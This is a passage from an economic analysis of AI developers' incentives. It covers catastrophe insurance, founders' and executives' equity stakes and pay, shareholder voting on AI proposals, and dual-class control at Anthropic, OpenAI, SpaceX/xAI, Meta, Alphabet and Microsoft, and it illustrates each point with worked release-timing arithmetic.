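Insurance could make developers pay now for some of the risk of that distant harm, if insurers inspect them and charge more for dangerous work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the most detailed case for this. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

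Trout proposes making a few leading developers buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have the same incentive to hurry as its parent. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual insurer. Each would then have a stake in its rivals' safety, and the mutual could use their engineers to judge risks that ordinary insurers do not understand.

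The model is American nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Reactor owners realised that one careless operator could ruin them all, so they set up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer requires its policyholders to join the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. A stock insurer covered operators' liability to outsiders before the accident, which Trout takes as a sign that mutuals work better. The comparison is not quite fair, because the mutual mainly covers damage to the owners' own plants and their lost output, which they already had reason to prevent. A powerful regulator also oversaw the industry.

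Setting a price is harder. Insurers have handled nuclear accidents fairly well, and life insurers have coped with pandemics, because they knew these events could happen even if they could not say how often. The attacks of September 11, 2001 and the long closures during Covid-19 caught them unprepared. Trout argues that governments did not foresee those events either, and that making insurers search for new threats would help. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects them to charge 6–10% of the maximum payout each year for a few hundred million dollars of AI catastrophe cover. A $300 million policy would cost $18–30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million for typical cyber insurance. He expects insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million unless the government intervenes.

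Losses from AI are especially difficult to insure when many customers depend on the same model. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, an insurer expects to pay $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If a fault in one shared model would cause all the losses at once, the expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. *The coverage gap* reports a similar concern from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400–500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a widely used model.

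Many insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI risks. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, while older policies leave it unclear whether some are covered. Criddle and Harris (2025) reported in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle large claims.

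Even a compulsory policy would cover only a small part of the worst harm. Trout estimates that the most commercial cover any company can buy is about $20 billion. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but a fair premium for a $2 billion policy is only $20 million. The policy could still prevent more harm than its premium reflects, because precautions against a $2 billion accident may also prevent a larger one. But an insurer that cannot judge how careful a developer is may have to base premiums on the developer's size or on how widely customers use its models. Trout accepts this but argues that such premiums could still discourage developers from deploying models too widely.

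The government could cover what insurers will not. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes preparing a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which combines private insurance for nuclear accidents with a limit on operators' liability. If developers got that protection free, they would be tempted, as the thrifts were, to gamble at a public insurer's expense. Trout argues that the government should charge developers a premium that reflects their risk and spend some of the money on safety. Officials would then have to price the risk of a disaster that has never happened, using information largely from the developers.

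## What the leaders of AI developers own and earn

Insurance and lawsuits would recover only part of the worst harm, so a developer's risk-taking depends heavily on what the people who set release dates stand to gain. Filings, court testimony and press reports allow estimates of this for most of them. In the release example, a risk-neutral leader hurried once delta (exposure to the company's value) passed 50 cents. The median S&P 500 chief executive's delta was $3.40 in 2014.

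### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's seven co-founders own almost equal parts of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, lists holdings from 231.8 million shares (Sam McCandlish) to 244.2 million (Tom Brown). Anthropic's filing gave no total, but it equated 846.8 million shares with 5% of the company in June 2026, counting shares that options and convertible notes could create. For Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the arithmetic is:

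total shares = 846.8 million ÷ 0.05 = 16.94 billion

delta = 1,000 × 240.6 million ÷ 16.94 billion = $14.20

The same calculation gives $13.70 for McCandlish and $14.40 for Brown. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, puts each founder's stake slightly higher, at 1.4–1.5%. The November listing, which raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, diluted these stakes a little. Investors bought about 980 million shares, and even if all of those were new, Amodei's delta would still be about $13.40. The founders also planned to sell some of their own shares, but the October filing left the number blank.

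At the listing price, Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion, roughly 300 times the median S&P 500 chief executive's holding in 2014. Each 1% change in the share price changed their value by about $200 million. His salary, which Anthropic doubled to $1.4 million in July 2026, is tiny by comparison. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that most of his 2025 pay also came as stock and options.

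The founders' vega is low for the size of their fortunes. Each founder's holding includes 2.2 million stock options, which make up less than 1% of it. In 2026 Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each received about 1.4 million more options and 2.9 million restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. Most of those units turn into shares over several years if the two stay at the company. According to Anthropic, the special share through which the founders vote together carries no economic rights, so it adds nothing to their delta.

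If the founders have the logarithmic utility used in the release example, holdings like these should make them wary of gambles that could destroy the company. In that example, a leader rushed only when the stake was worth less than about a third of the leader's other wealth. The founders probably have little wealth outside Anthropic, so each would have to sell about three-quarters of the stake before the example would predict rushing. But losing to a rival would also wipe out much of a founder's fortune. If a founder sees that as the bigger danger, having so much wealth in one company becomes a reason to hurry.

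### Does a pledged dollar still motivate?

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though Gerut notes that the pledges are not legally binding. A founder who keeps the remaining 20% has a delta of 0.2 × $14.20 = $2.84, which is below the S&P 500 median but well above 50 cents.

The lower figure assumes that founders don't care about money they will give away. Suppose a founder values a donated dollar at w times a dollar kept:

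effective delta = $14.20 × (0.2 + 0.8w)

| Value of a donated dollar (w) | Effective delta |
|---|---|
| 0 | $2.84 |
| 0.5 | $8.52 |
| 1 | $14.20 |

w is unlikely to be zero, because large donors choose their causes, get public credit and gain influence, and many care about the results. A founder who thinks the money would do more good in charity than in a private account would have a w above 1.

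Pledging money to charity may also make a founder more willing to gamble. A second billion dollars adds little to a person's comfort, but it may save nearly as many lives as the first if spent on vaccines. A donor therefore has less reason to avoid risk with money meant for charity. In the release example, a founder who cared only about the average donation would rush, because rushing makes the company worth more on average.

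On the other hand, someone who cares about strangers enough to give them billions should also care about harming them. Rushing raises the average value of a 1.42% stake by 0.0142 × 4 = 0.057 and causes expected outside harm of 40. A founder would therefore wait if they weighed a dollar of harm to strangers even 1/700 as heavily as a dollar of personal gain. A sincere donor easily meets that standard. Such a founder might still rush if they underestimated the danger or believed that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead. The second belief may be true, but it is also convenient for someone with $20 billion of Anthropic's shares.

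Amodei has so far put 4.6 million shares, about 2% of what he has pledged, into donor-advised funds, which can give money only to charity. He still votes those shares but cannot take them back. He could legally change his mind about the rest of the pledge, so it seems safer to treat his delta as somewhere between $3 and $14 than to use the lower figure.

### Sam Altman's lack of equity

OpenAI's chief executive has almost no direct financial interest in the company's value. His salary was $76,001 (Burleigh, 2025, *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company*), and he has described it as whatever the minimum is for health insurance. OpenAI gave him no shares when it restructured in October 2025 (Sophia, *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake in newly restructured form*).

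That had not changed by autumn 2026. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reports that Altman said in a September interview that he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver" of exposure to OpenAI. It comes from an old investment in Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he once ran. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he confirmed this indirect interest in court in May. Altman now regrets not taking shares, partly because he thinks not having them has made people trust him less.

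The salaried leader in the release example waited because rushing put $10 million of future pay at risk. Ten years of Altman's salary come to only $760,000, and a one-in-five chance of losing that costs $152,000 on average. In the example, a stake of 0.0038% would be enough to outweigh it:

4 billion × 0.000038 = $152,000

At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a stake of that size would be worth about $32 million. A leader who takes no equity has one less reason to hurry, but also one less reason to wait if they take almost no salary.

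Altman has other things to gain and lose. When an interviewer asked whether he does the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true" and called the job the most interesting and impactful in the world. A leader who loves the job might guard it, as the managers of mutual thrifts guarded theirs. Suppose he values keeping the job at J and a triumph at an extra v. Waiting is worth J and rushing is worth 0.8 × (J + v), so he rushes only if v is more than a quarter of J. Outsiders can't measure either value, but v may be very high for someone who wants to leave a mark on history.

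One piece of testimony counts against the idea that a leader without equity will be careful. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a sworn deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She also said she did not believe he was telling the truth. Murati now runs a competing company, and a single episode can't establish a motive. In the September interview, Altman said that OpenAI is prepared to grow more slowly than it could and to let its share price fall after a listing, but he has not yet faced that choice.

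### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's suppliers

A leader who owns no shares in a developer can still own shares in companies that benefit when the developer grows. A court exhibit showed that at the end of 2025 Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest were $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. He also held $3.2 million in the chip maker Cerebras, which has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI.

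Helion matters most here because it hopes to sell electricity to OpenAI, and OpenAI needs more electricity as its models grow. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a successful rush in the release example raised Helion's value by 5% and a failure cut it by 10%. On average Altman's stake would gain:

$1.7 billion × (0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.10) = $34 million

That equals the average gain from owning 0.85% of the developer in the example, a delta of $8.50. If Helion's value hardly depends on OpenAI, the true figure could be close to zero. Helion has no revenue yet, so investors value it on its prospects, which a large customer could change a great deal.

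A deal between OpenAI and a company Altman partly owns can also enrich him directly. The House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies, citing press reports that he had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. On paper, his $1.7 billion stake would have grown to more than $10 billion. He would have gained as much from a stake of about 1% in OpenAI if the company's value had doubled.

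OpenAI did not make that investment, but other investors later raised Helion's valuation. According to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese account of American press reports, the valuation reached $15.5 billion in June 2026, and Altman's stake was worth at least $4.1 billion.

Altman testified that he recused himself "on both sides" from a 2024 agreement between OpenAI and Helion, though he had earlier asked OpenAI's board to look into working with Helion and vouched for the idea. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that he left Helion's board in March 2026 so that the companies could explore further deals. Recusal addresses the risk that he will negotiate a bad contract for OpenAI, but it has less effect on his general interest in growth. Decisions about how fast to train and release models also determine how much power and computing OpenAI buys, and he cannot recuse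 himself from those decisions while remaining its leader.

### Greg Brockman

Altman's closest colleague has the opposite position. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested no money of his own. Newsday (2026) reports both facts along with OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, which makes the calculation easy:

delta = 1,000 × 30 ÷ 852 = about $35

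This is two and a half times the delta of an Anthropic founder before the pledge. Musk's lawyers drew attention to a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). A private note from that long ago is weak evidence about decisions in 2026. The size of his stake is better evidence, and it means that OpenAI's leaders are not all indifferent to the company's value.

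Brockman also has a stake in some of Altman's outside investments. In 2017 Altman gave him a percentage of the Altman family office, then worth $10 million, and Brockman owns shares in Cerebras and Helion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026). By Fama and Jensen's standard, a president whose wealth rises with the chief executive's investments is poorly placed to approve or check the chief executive's decisions.

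### Elon Musk's milestone awards

SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, gave its chief executive, Elon Musk, 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards before it listed in June 2026. According to Gerut, both awards depend on the company's market value reaching certain milestones. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other data centres in space. If Musk met all the goals, the awards could be worth $650–700 billion, at an implied share price of about $500–540.

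These shares come on top of Musk's existing stake, which Forbes estimated at about 43% of the combined company after SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026. Allowing for some dilution when the company listed, his delta is roughly $400, nearly thirty times Amodei's.

A milestone award resembles an option because it pays nothing if the company misses the target, whether by a little or a lot. Suppose a company is worth 100, and its leader will receive 5% of the shares if its value reaches 200. A steady plan is certain to raise the value to 110. A gamble has a 25% chance of raising it to 200 and a 75% chance of cutting it to 60, for an average of 95. The table shows the average payoff for three risk-neutral leaders.

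| Leader's existing stake | Steady plan | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 × 5% × 200 = 2.5 | Gamble |
| 10% | 11 | 9.5 + 2.5 = 12 | Gamble |
| 40% | 44 | 38 + 2.5 = 40.5 | Steady plan |

The first two leaders choose a gamble that costs the company 15 on average. An ordinary option's payoff would rise gradually above 200, but the milestone award jumps from nothing to its full value. The temptation to gamble is therefore especially strong when the company is just short of the target. Once the company has passed the target and the award's shares have vested, they are ordinary shares.

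The third leader refuses because the gamble would lose more on the existing 40% stake than the award would bring in. With these numbers, the award encourages the gamble only if the leader already owns less than one-sixth of the company. To change the choice of a leader who owns 40%, the award would have to exceed 12% of the company. Musk's awards may therefore influence him less than their size suggests.

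The second condition weakens the incentive further. If the leader in the example also had to found a colony on Mars, with a 5% chance of success, the award would add only 0.125 to the gamble's average payoff. Any leader with more than about 0.8% of the company would then choose the steady plan. A quick release of an AI model could raise SpaceX's market value but would do little to help settle Mars. The data-centre award is more closely connected to AI, because computing in space makes commercial sense only if demand for computing keeps growing rapidly.

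Musk also has great wealth in Tesla, whose shareholders approved another milestone award for him in November 2025, potentially worth about $1 trillion. In October 2026 he promised to give every child in America one of his SpaceX shares. The gift would take about 73 million shares, around 6% of the number in the two awards, so it would hardly affect his incentives.

### Leaders of larger companies

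Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, owned about 13% of the company in 2025, giving him a delta of about $130. He takes a salary of $1, and Meta gives him no new share awards because it considers his existing stake a sufficient incentive. Nearly all his wealth is in Meta. By the reasoning applied to Anthropic's founders, he should be cautious too, but Meta earns its money from advertising and could survive the failure of an AI model.

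To see why this matters, put the developer from the release example inside a company worth 1,000. Waiting leaves the whole company at 1,000, a successful rush raises it to 1,030 and a failed one cuts it to 900. Take a leader with logarithmic utility whose entire fortune is in the company's shares, and set the score for waiting at zero:

rush = 0.8 × ln 1.03 + 0.2 × ln 0.90 = 0.003

The leader rushes, but would not do so at an independent developer, where failure would leave nothing. A large company also has more assets for victims to claim. If it had to pay for the full outside harm of 200, it would be worth 700 after a failure and rushing would score −0.048, so the leader would wait. The incentives of Zuckerberg and Musk therefore depend heavily on whether courts make their companies pay.

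Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a hired manager. His reported pay for 2025 was $10.9 million, most of it for personal security. Stanciuc adds that the figure is $213.9 million under another official measure, which includes changes in the value of stock Pichai has not yet fully earned. Though Pichai's holding of about 0.02% in 2025 is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, it gives him a delta of only 20 cents. He also has performance shares, which have some vega because they can pay from nothing to double the target, depending on how Alphabet's return compares with other large companies'. Alphabet has not published comparable figures for Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and is closer to its release decisions.

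Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which trains its own models and owns a large part of OpenAI, has a similar profile. He owned fewer than a million of Microsoft's roughly 7.4 billion shares in 2025, which gave him a delta below 14 cents. Microsoft paid him $96.5 million that year, mostly in shares.

### Pay tied to security

Microsoft has gone further than most technology companies in making executives' pay depend on security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024, after state-backed hackers had broken into the company's systems, that a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on their cybersecurity work. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to take the breaches into account when setting his cash bonus for the financial year that ended that month. He received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have been paid.

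That cut was about 7% of his $79.1 million total pay for the year. A fall of one or two per cent in Microsoft's share price would have cost him as much. The bonus rewards protecting Microsoft and its customers from intruders, which is only one part of AI safety. None of the conditions reported for Amodei's or Musk's awards concerns safety.

Even a modest penalty could influence a hired manager, however. In the release example, ignoring salary, a leader with 0.014% of the company gains $560,000 on average by rushing. Since the leader has a one-in-five chance of paying a penalty for failure, it would have to exceed $2.8 million to make that leader wait. For a leader with Amodei's percentage, it would have to exceed $284 million. Boards could plausibly put $2.8 million at risk, but they cannot take $284 million out of a founder's annual pay, so a founder's safety penalty would have to come out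 of the founder's existing shares.

### Staff with shares

Leaders need employees to build the models and can rarely ignore them when they act together, even though employees don't choose release dates. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Across roughly 4,000 people, that comes to $6 billion, or 46% of the company's revenue. Google's average before it went public in 2004 was about a sixth as much after adjusting for inflation. OpenAI pays this much largely to keep its researchers from leaving for competitors.

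At the $830 billion valuation that Fore uses, an employee with $1.5 million of shares has a delta of only about a fifth of a cent. But as with chief executives, a small percentage of a company can be a large part of someone's wealth. If a long delay lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth, the employee would lose $150,000 on one year's shares, compared with starting salaries of a little over $200,000 for many jobs. If the valuation rose to $1 trillion, the same shares would gain about $307,000.

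A stake in the company gives staff a reason to resist anyone who threatens its valuation. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman while employees were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman returned within days. Many were loyal to him or distrusted the board's explanation, so it is unclear how much the money mattered. But a board will find it harder to dismiss a leader or stop a release if it expects staff to lose a lot of money as a result.

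Equity can also discourage people from speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of former employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox published them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. Former employees who had noticed a safety problem would still have had to weigh a public warning against the risk of losing most of their savings.

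Staff will not necessarily favour haste. Employees with most of their wealth in one company have the same reason as its founders to fear a disaster that destroys it. Once they can sell their shares, they can move that wealth elsewhere. A stock market listing might therefore reduce both their interest in a higher valuation and their fear of a collapse.

### Comparing the leaders

The predictions below are about how willing leaders are to hurry a release. They assume that leaders respond to money as described in the release example, and they don't account for leaders' personal convictions.

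| Leader | Stake and delta | Option-like pay | Wealth elsewhere | Predicted appetite for risk | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and each Anthropic co-founder | About 1.4%; $14, or $3 after the pledge | Small | Probably little | Low for gambles that could ruin the company; higher if a rival is close | How much they value pledged money, and how many shares they sell |
| Altman | No direct stake; close to $0 | None known | Over $2 billion in companies dealing with OpenAI | Unclear, with some push towards growth | How much he values power and his job, and how far Helion depends on OpenAI |
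| Brockman | About 3.5%; $35 | Not public | Stakes in Helion, Cerebras and Altman's family office | Low for ruinous gambles; otherwise favours growth | How much of his wealth is outside OpenAI |
| Musk | About 40%; $400 | 1.3 billion milestone shares | Very large, mainly Tesla | High, because SpaceX could survive an AI failure | Whether he thinks he can meet the milestones, and whether victims could make SpaceX pay |
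| Zuckerberg | About 13%; $130 | None | Little compared with his Meta shares | Fairly high, because Meta could survive an AI failure | Whether victims could make Meta pay |
| Pichai | About 0.02%; $0.20 | Performance shares | Not public | Moderate | How far one AI release affects Alphabet's return |
| Nadella | Under 0.014%; less than $0.14 | Performance shares | Not public | Moderate, with a small restraint from security-linked pay | How strictly the board judges security |

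## Conventional corporations and founder control

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which has included xAI since February 2026, are ordinary corporations with listed shares. Under company law, their directors are expected to serve the company and its shareholders, while courts and regulators mostly deal with harm to outsiders. Shareholders have more influence over the leader at Microsoft, where each share carries one vote and nobody controls the company, than at the other three, where one or two founders hold most of the votes.

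### Shareholders who own a little of everything

Most shares in large American companies belong to savers and funds that hold hundreds of companies at once. In the release example, the risk-averse leader became cautious when their stake reached about a third of their other wealth. Someone with 3% of their pension in Alphabet is far below that level. Diversified shareholders can therefore judge a gamble by its average payoff, and they gain 4 on average by rushing.

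*Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Faccio, Marchica and Mura, 2011) reconstructed the portfolios of large shareholders in European companies and found that companies made riskier investments when their controlling shareholder was diversified. The study measured only financial risk.

### Would a universal owner object?

An investor who holds the whole market also owns the companies that a dangerous product might damage. Hawley and Williams (2000), in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism*, called such an investor a universal owner and argued that it should oppose a company that profits by imposing costs on the rest of the portfolio.

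Suppose a fund owns 6% of the developer in the release example and 6% of every other listed company. Rushing gains the developer 4 on average, so the fund's share is 0.06 × 4 = 0.24. If a fraction f of the expected outside harm of 40 falls on listed companies, the fund loses 0.06 × 40 × f on average. It should oppose rushing when f is more than 4 ÷ 40, or 10%. A cyberattack that shut down banks and hospitals might put more than 10% of the harm on listed companies. Fraud against pensioners probably would not, since little of the loss would reduce share prices.

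The threshold rises if AI growth raises the value of the fund's other holdings. If rushing also added 10 on average to the value of chip makers and power companies, f would have to exceed 14 ÷ 40, or 35%.

Funds also have weak reasons to act. A manager who charges 0.05% a year and prevents a $1 billion loss to its portfolio earns an extra $500,000 in annual fees, and rival funds that did nothing also gain. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* that index-fund managers therefore spend too little on supervising companies and defer too much to executives.

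The best evidence that large index fund managers sometimes act comes from climate change. Azar, Duro and colleagues (2021), in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street focused their private meetings on large emitters, and that companies in which they held larger stakes later emitted less. The link may have other causes. BlackRock's public support has also fallen, from nearly half of environmental and social proposals in 2021 to about 4% in 2024.

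Shareholder votes at Alphabet and Meta in 2026 give a more direct test. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data company's analysis, estimated how outside shareholders voted by excluding the ten-vote shares held by the founders and other insiders. In *Meta AGM Results*, the newsletter writer corpgov made the same estimate for Meta by excluding Mark Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares.

| Shareholder proposal | Official support | Estimated support among other shareholders |
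|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: write AI oversight into a board committee's duties | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of AI data use | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta: report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: data protection and chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta: end the two-class share structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |

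A large majority of outside shareholders want equal voting rights, but most did not vote for more oversight of AI. All five AI proposals would have failed even if the founders' shares had not been counted.

These proposals were modest, and none would have delayed a model. A fund might also have voted no because it preferred to raise the matter privately, or because it thought the board had already dealt with it. Alphabet (2026) told shareholders that its existing committees oversaw AI risks. Outside shareholders sometimes support proposals about social harm in much larger numbers. According to a filing published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, more than 46% of independent votes at Meta in 2025 backed a proposal on hateful content. But universal owners have not yet shown that they would restrain a developer.

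### The price of an unexplained delay

Investors see that a company has postponed a model, but often cannot tell why. Suppose the developer in the release example waits to finish its safety work and is actually worth 100. If investors think there is an even chance that the model has failed and the company is worth only 60, they will value it at 80. A leader who plans to sell shares this year would compare that 80 with the 104 that investors would pay for a company about to launch, so the apparent reward for rushing grows from 4 to 24.

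In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed about 400 financial executives on how they handle pressure to meet earnings targets. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a target, and more than half said they would delay a worthwhile project. Safety testing is vulnerable to that kind of cut, though the same pressure could also slow AI development when investors think it costs too much.

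Investors can also punish haste. In February 2023, Alphabet lost roughly $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error. Investors were also worried that Microsoft had overtaken Google, so Alphabet's managers could have seen the drop as a reason either to check more carefully or to move faster.

A takeover is the harshest form of market pressure, because a bidder can buy a company for less than they think it is worth and replace its leader. The four companies here are so large that hardly anyone could finance a hostile bid. SpaceX, for example, was worth about $1.8 trillion at its listing price. Low's study of Delaware companies suggests that protection from takeovers makes managers somewhat more cautious, mainly where their vega (the sensitivity of their wealth to stock volatility) is low.

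Smaller developers are more exposed to takeover. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a developer that had struggled to find customers, and paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its models. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. OpenAI's board refused, which it could do because a nonprofit controlled the company. A developer with widely held ordinary shares would have found it harder to turn down a generous bid, especially if a long delay had lowered its share price.

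### A business worth protecting

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that American banks took few risks for decades, even though deposit insurance rewarded gambling, because restrictions on competition made a banking licence very profitable and a bank that failed would lose it. Economists call the value of those future profits franchise value. Keeley measured each bank's market power by comparing the market value of its assets with their value in its accounts. Banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that lenders thought them safer. As deregulation let in competitors, the licences lost value and banks took more risk.

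The same reasoning applies to the AI developer in the earlier example, whose parent company has other businesses worth 900. Rushing still gains 4 on average if a failure destroys only the AI business. If the failure also drives customers away from the other businesses and reduces their value by D, the average gain becomes 4 − 0.2D, which is negative once D exceeds 20. The parent's owners should therefore prefer to wait if a failure would reduce the value of the other businesses by more than about 2.2%.

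Alphabet and Meta have businesses to lose. Meta made an operating profit of $83.28 billion on revenue of $200.97 billion in 2025, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026). An investor filing published by ICCR (2026) describes a preliminary European finding that Facebook and Instagram fail to keep out children under 13, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of turnover. On 2025 figures, the maximum fine would be $12 billion, or about 53 days of operating profit, which would be a setback but would not threaten the company.

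Franchise value discourages a company from taking risks only while waiting keeps the franchise safe. Google Search and related advertising brought in 56% of Alphabet's revenue in 2025, and an AI assistant that answers questions directly could replace much of it. If waiting let rivals take 5% of the parent's existing business, the parent would lose 45, far more than the 20 it might lose from customers leaving after a failed rush. The banks Keeley studied took more risk when competition eroded their profits, and we should expect the same of a search company that expects to lose business to rivals.

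### An AI unit and a stand-alone developer

A profitable parent can pay for a delay from its own cash. Suppose waiting costs 20 in salaries and computing, after which the developer will be worth 120, so the net value is still 100. A stand-alone developer has to sell shares to raise the 20. If investors think it will be worth only 100, they demand a fifth of the company. The existing owners keep four-fifths of 120, or 96, so their average gain from rushing doubles from 4 to 8.

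After a failed launch, the parent also has assets left that victims may be able to claim. The table assumes that the parent's other businesses lose no customers after a failure.

| | Stand-alone developer | AI unit of a profitable parent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of waiting to the owners | 96 | 100, plus the other 900 |
| Owners' wealth in the company after a failed launch | 0 | 900 |
| Average gain from rushing, if victims win nothing | 8 | 4 |
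| Average gain from rushing, if victims can claim all 200 | 8 | 4 − 0.2 × 200 = −36 |

If courts made companies pay for the harm they caused, the large parent would be much more careful than the other company. If courts did not, the two would be about equally careful under risk-neutral owners, though a leader whose fortune is in the company may still take more risks at the parent.

A parent company can also do more damage with a bad release. Meta's apps averaged 3.58 billion daily users in December 2025, so Meta can release a new model to a large share of the world's population within days, while most stand-alone developers have to find users first.

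Some parent companies own part of a rival, so they lose less if they fall behind it. If a delay at Microsoft sent 20 units of business to OpenAI, Microsoft would recover about 5.4 units through its 27% stake. Google similarly owns part of Anthropic, and a Google executive sits on SpaceX's board, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*.

SpaceX fits the description of a rich parent least well. Alphabet's operations produced $164.7 billion in cash in 2025, and $73 billion remained after record capital spending. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and another $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its June listing raised a great deal of money, but Fortune (2026) calculated beforehand that debts and a purchase of radio spectrum would leave less than $18 billion for building AI infrastructure. However,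 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, an unusual arrangement that means SpaceX can earn money from AI even if its own models fall behind.

### Founders who cannot be outvoted

The founders of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX hold shares with ten votes each, while the public can buy shares with one vote or, at Alphabet, none.

| Company | Founder | Share of votes, 2026 | Share of ownership |
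|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | About 13.5% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page | 27.4% | Less than 11% for both founders together |
| Alphabet | Sergey Brin | 25.3% | (as above) |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 82.3% | About 42% before the listing |
| Microsoft | None in control | One vote per share | – |

The Alphabet ownership figure comes from *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal published by the investor network PRI. The figure for Musk's ownership comes from public pension fund overseers' objection, which Fortune (2026) reported. BlackRock, the largest outside holder that Alphabet and Meta name, has under 3% of the votes at each.

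Unequal votes are only one of the ways SpaceX's rules limit shareholders' power. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he owns most of those shares, so nobody else can remove him. Shareholders need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, to sue directors on the company's behalf or to put most kinds of proposal to a vote. They cannot bring class actions. By contrast, Musk said in 2024 that he wanted about a quarter of Tesla's votes, "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned", as quoted in *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026).

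Meta's board argues that its structure lets managers focus on the long term. The argument has some force for safety, because a founder who cannot be dismissed can let the share price fall to 80 during a delay and wait for it to recover to 100. But the same founder can also pursue a gamble that shareholders dislike. Suppose a project would lose Meta $15 billion on average. Zuckerberg would bear about $2 billion of the loss and would go ahead if he valued the prestige or excitement at more than that, whereas a sole owner would have to value it at more than $15 billion.

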